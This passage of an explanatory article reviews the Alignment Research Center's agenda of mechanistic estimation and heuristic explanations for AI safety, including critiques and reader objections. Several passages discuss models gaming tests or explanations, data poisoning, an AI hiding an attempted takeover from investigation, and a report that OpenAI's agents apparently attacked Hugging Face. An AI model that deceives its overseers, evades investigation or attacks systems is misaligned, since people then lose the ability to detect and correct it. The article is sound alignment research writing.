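| Estimate a safety-relevant quantity for a trained model | Conjectured | None for a fully trained network |
| Train the model against the estimate | Partly shown | A tiny student network that imitated a random one |

The plan's first difficulty is describing structure. Winer's best guess is to use a notion from compression called *sophistication*. The sophistication of a string of symbols is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. A random string has low sophistication because it is typical of the set of all strings of its length, which a short program can describe. Sophistication would give a more precise form to ARC's suggestion that trained weights are a typical draw from some structured distribution.

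Running time matters too. AlphaZero, a game-playing network, learned without any outside training data, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce it exactly, but only by repeating the whole of training. Winer suggests that advice might instead be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before, though he calls many of these thoughts half-baked.

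Wu and colleagues also expect that methods for trained networks will need access to the course of training. Matolcsi thinks ARC might therefore have to ask a company to start training again if it had trained its base model years earlier and now only adapted it to new uses. Training usually begins with predicting text, so the explanation would first have to cover why the model predicts text well. It would also have to be general enough for later training to turn it into an explanation of, say, why the diamond appears safe. Matolcsi finds this prospect daunting.

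ARC forbids estimators to extrapolate from samples of a model's behaviour, but some facts about real data, such as how often people ask for help with homework, can't be deduced and have to be measured. Winer justifies treating the two differently by arguing that gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature in that way. He makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants misleading training data.

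For example, suppose the inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0. An analysis of the model shows that it fails whenever the input exceeds 4, which happens about once in 32,000 inputs. Someone who just counts failures in 10,000 examples will see none about 73 per cent of the time. If they instead use the examples to estimate the mean and calculate the failure rate from it, their estimate will typically be within about 4 per cent of the true rate.

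The improvement relies on assuming that the distribution is normal. If one input in a thousand came from a distribution three times as wide, failures would be about four times as common, and 10,000 examples could easily fail to show it. Estimating rare failures therefore requires an accurate description of the data as well as an explanation of the model. Winer reports that ARC has spent very little time on this problem, though he now sees it as a set of well-defined technical questions. Wu and colleagues list it among the key open challenges.

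The final step needs a precise definition of good behaviour, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda. He wants AI systems to act on a user's current preferences and leave hard questions to the user's future judgement, without influencing that judgement.

Matolcsi puts the probability that the full plan works at about zero, but recalls that people at ARC usually put it at 10 to 20 per cent. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

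### Whether interpretability needs a universal theory

Dmitry Vaintrob had raised a broader doubt in a comment on Hilton's earlier overview of ARC's research. He liked the idea of asking which parts of a network researchers can treat as noise or as independent. But Hilton's overview seemed to suggest that a theory of independence should be the foundation for all of interpretability, and Vaintrob saw no strong evidence for that. He compared ARC's position to Stephen Wolfram's belief that a theory of all physics can be built from simple computer programs called cellular automata. Cellular automata may be interesting and even useful to physicists without being the basis of physics.

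He objected that surprise accounting can measure an interpretation someone already has but gives no method for finding one. He also saw no defensible link from heuristic arguments to the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues. There are many ways to weaken the idea of a proof, and the presumption of independence is only one of them.

Vaintrob wanted ARC to propose particular assumptions and test them on real networks. One such assumption might specify what to treat as independent in an image model that recognises or generates the random-looking texture of a cat's fur. He thought useful mathematics usually develops through work on specific systems. Physicists arrived at some of their deepest theories by asking why certain materials behave alike, and their simplifying assumptions hold for a broad class of systems that differ in many ways. He expected that studying nearly realistic networks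 would lead to more elegant mathematics than trying to assume nothing about them.

Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began work on heuristic explanations. He was comfortable defending the search for a primarily mathematical notion of explanation, but was less committed to ARC's more specific ideas. He thought ARC had concentrated too much on the narrowest of them. He also argued that conventional interpretability had rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob replied that by this standard Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops.

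ARC has since moved some way towards what Vaintrob asked for. Comparing an estimator with sampling tests its assumptions on specific networks, and the assumptions can fail the test, as they did for the deeper networks in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. However, most of these networks have random weights, so the results provide little evidence about which assumptions suit a model of cats.

### Objections to the revised plan

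One reader of *Returning to ARC* asked why a model that had learned to game tests would not also learn to game explanations. Christiano replied that an adversarial model can imitate a good one on every training input, so a loss based on behaviour would be the same for both. A mechanistic estimate can also cover what the model would do on other inputs, so training could penalise the model for bad behaviour it has never shown. The reply explains why the two kinds of training differ, but until researchers have an estimator for trained networks, they can't check how hard it is to fool.

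Even a good estimator would not directly identify a model's intentions. If a chess program stopped trying to win, its estimated chance of winning would fall, but no output would show that it had stopped trying. To detect an attempted AI takeover, Christiano would ask for the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. That probability should rise sharply when the attempt begins, unless the AI system could hide the takeover from any investigation. One could instead ask what people would find if they shut down every AI system at the most revealing moment and then investigated. Christiano thinks answering such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, though he considers it far from bulletproof.

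Another reader doubted that a model's computation contains the facts needed to judge its behaviour. An employee who departs from a manager's instructions may be acting well or badly, depending on what the manager wanted, whether the manager was mistaken and how the decision affects others. Similarly, a complete account of a model's weights would not be enough to tell whether its actions served people's purposes. The reader accepted that explanations could give strong assurance on narrower questions, such as whether a system accessed data it should not have.

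The reader who asked about gaming explanations also asked what would preserve a property's intended meaning when ARC turned an explanation into a loss function. Christiano replied that ARC is starting with computational behaviour, which it can define precisely, and will then move on to observable events with straightforward definitions. The hardest stage involves things that nobody can define so directly, such as the presence of a diamond. He hopes to identify the diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe, but admits that he is far from a complete account. The doubt about people's purposes therefore does not undermine the estimation methods, but it limits what developers could use them to estimate.

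Other readers asked whether the approach could judge the long-term consequences of a model's actions, and whether it would work for models that keep learning after release. The weights of such a model keep changing, so developers would presumably have to keep updating the explanation. Readers also asked about groups of agents that interact over long periods, as OpenAI's agents apparently did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Each agent's inputs then include messages from the others. Under ARC's rule, those messages are the product of computation, so an explanation of one agent would have to cover the others.
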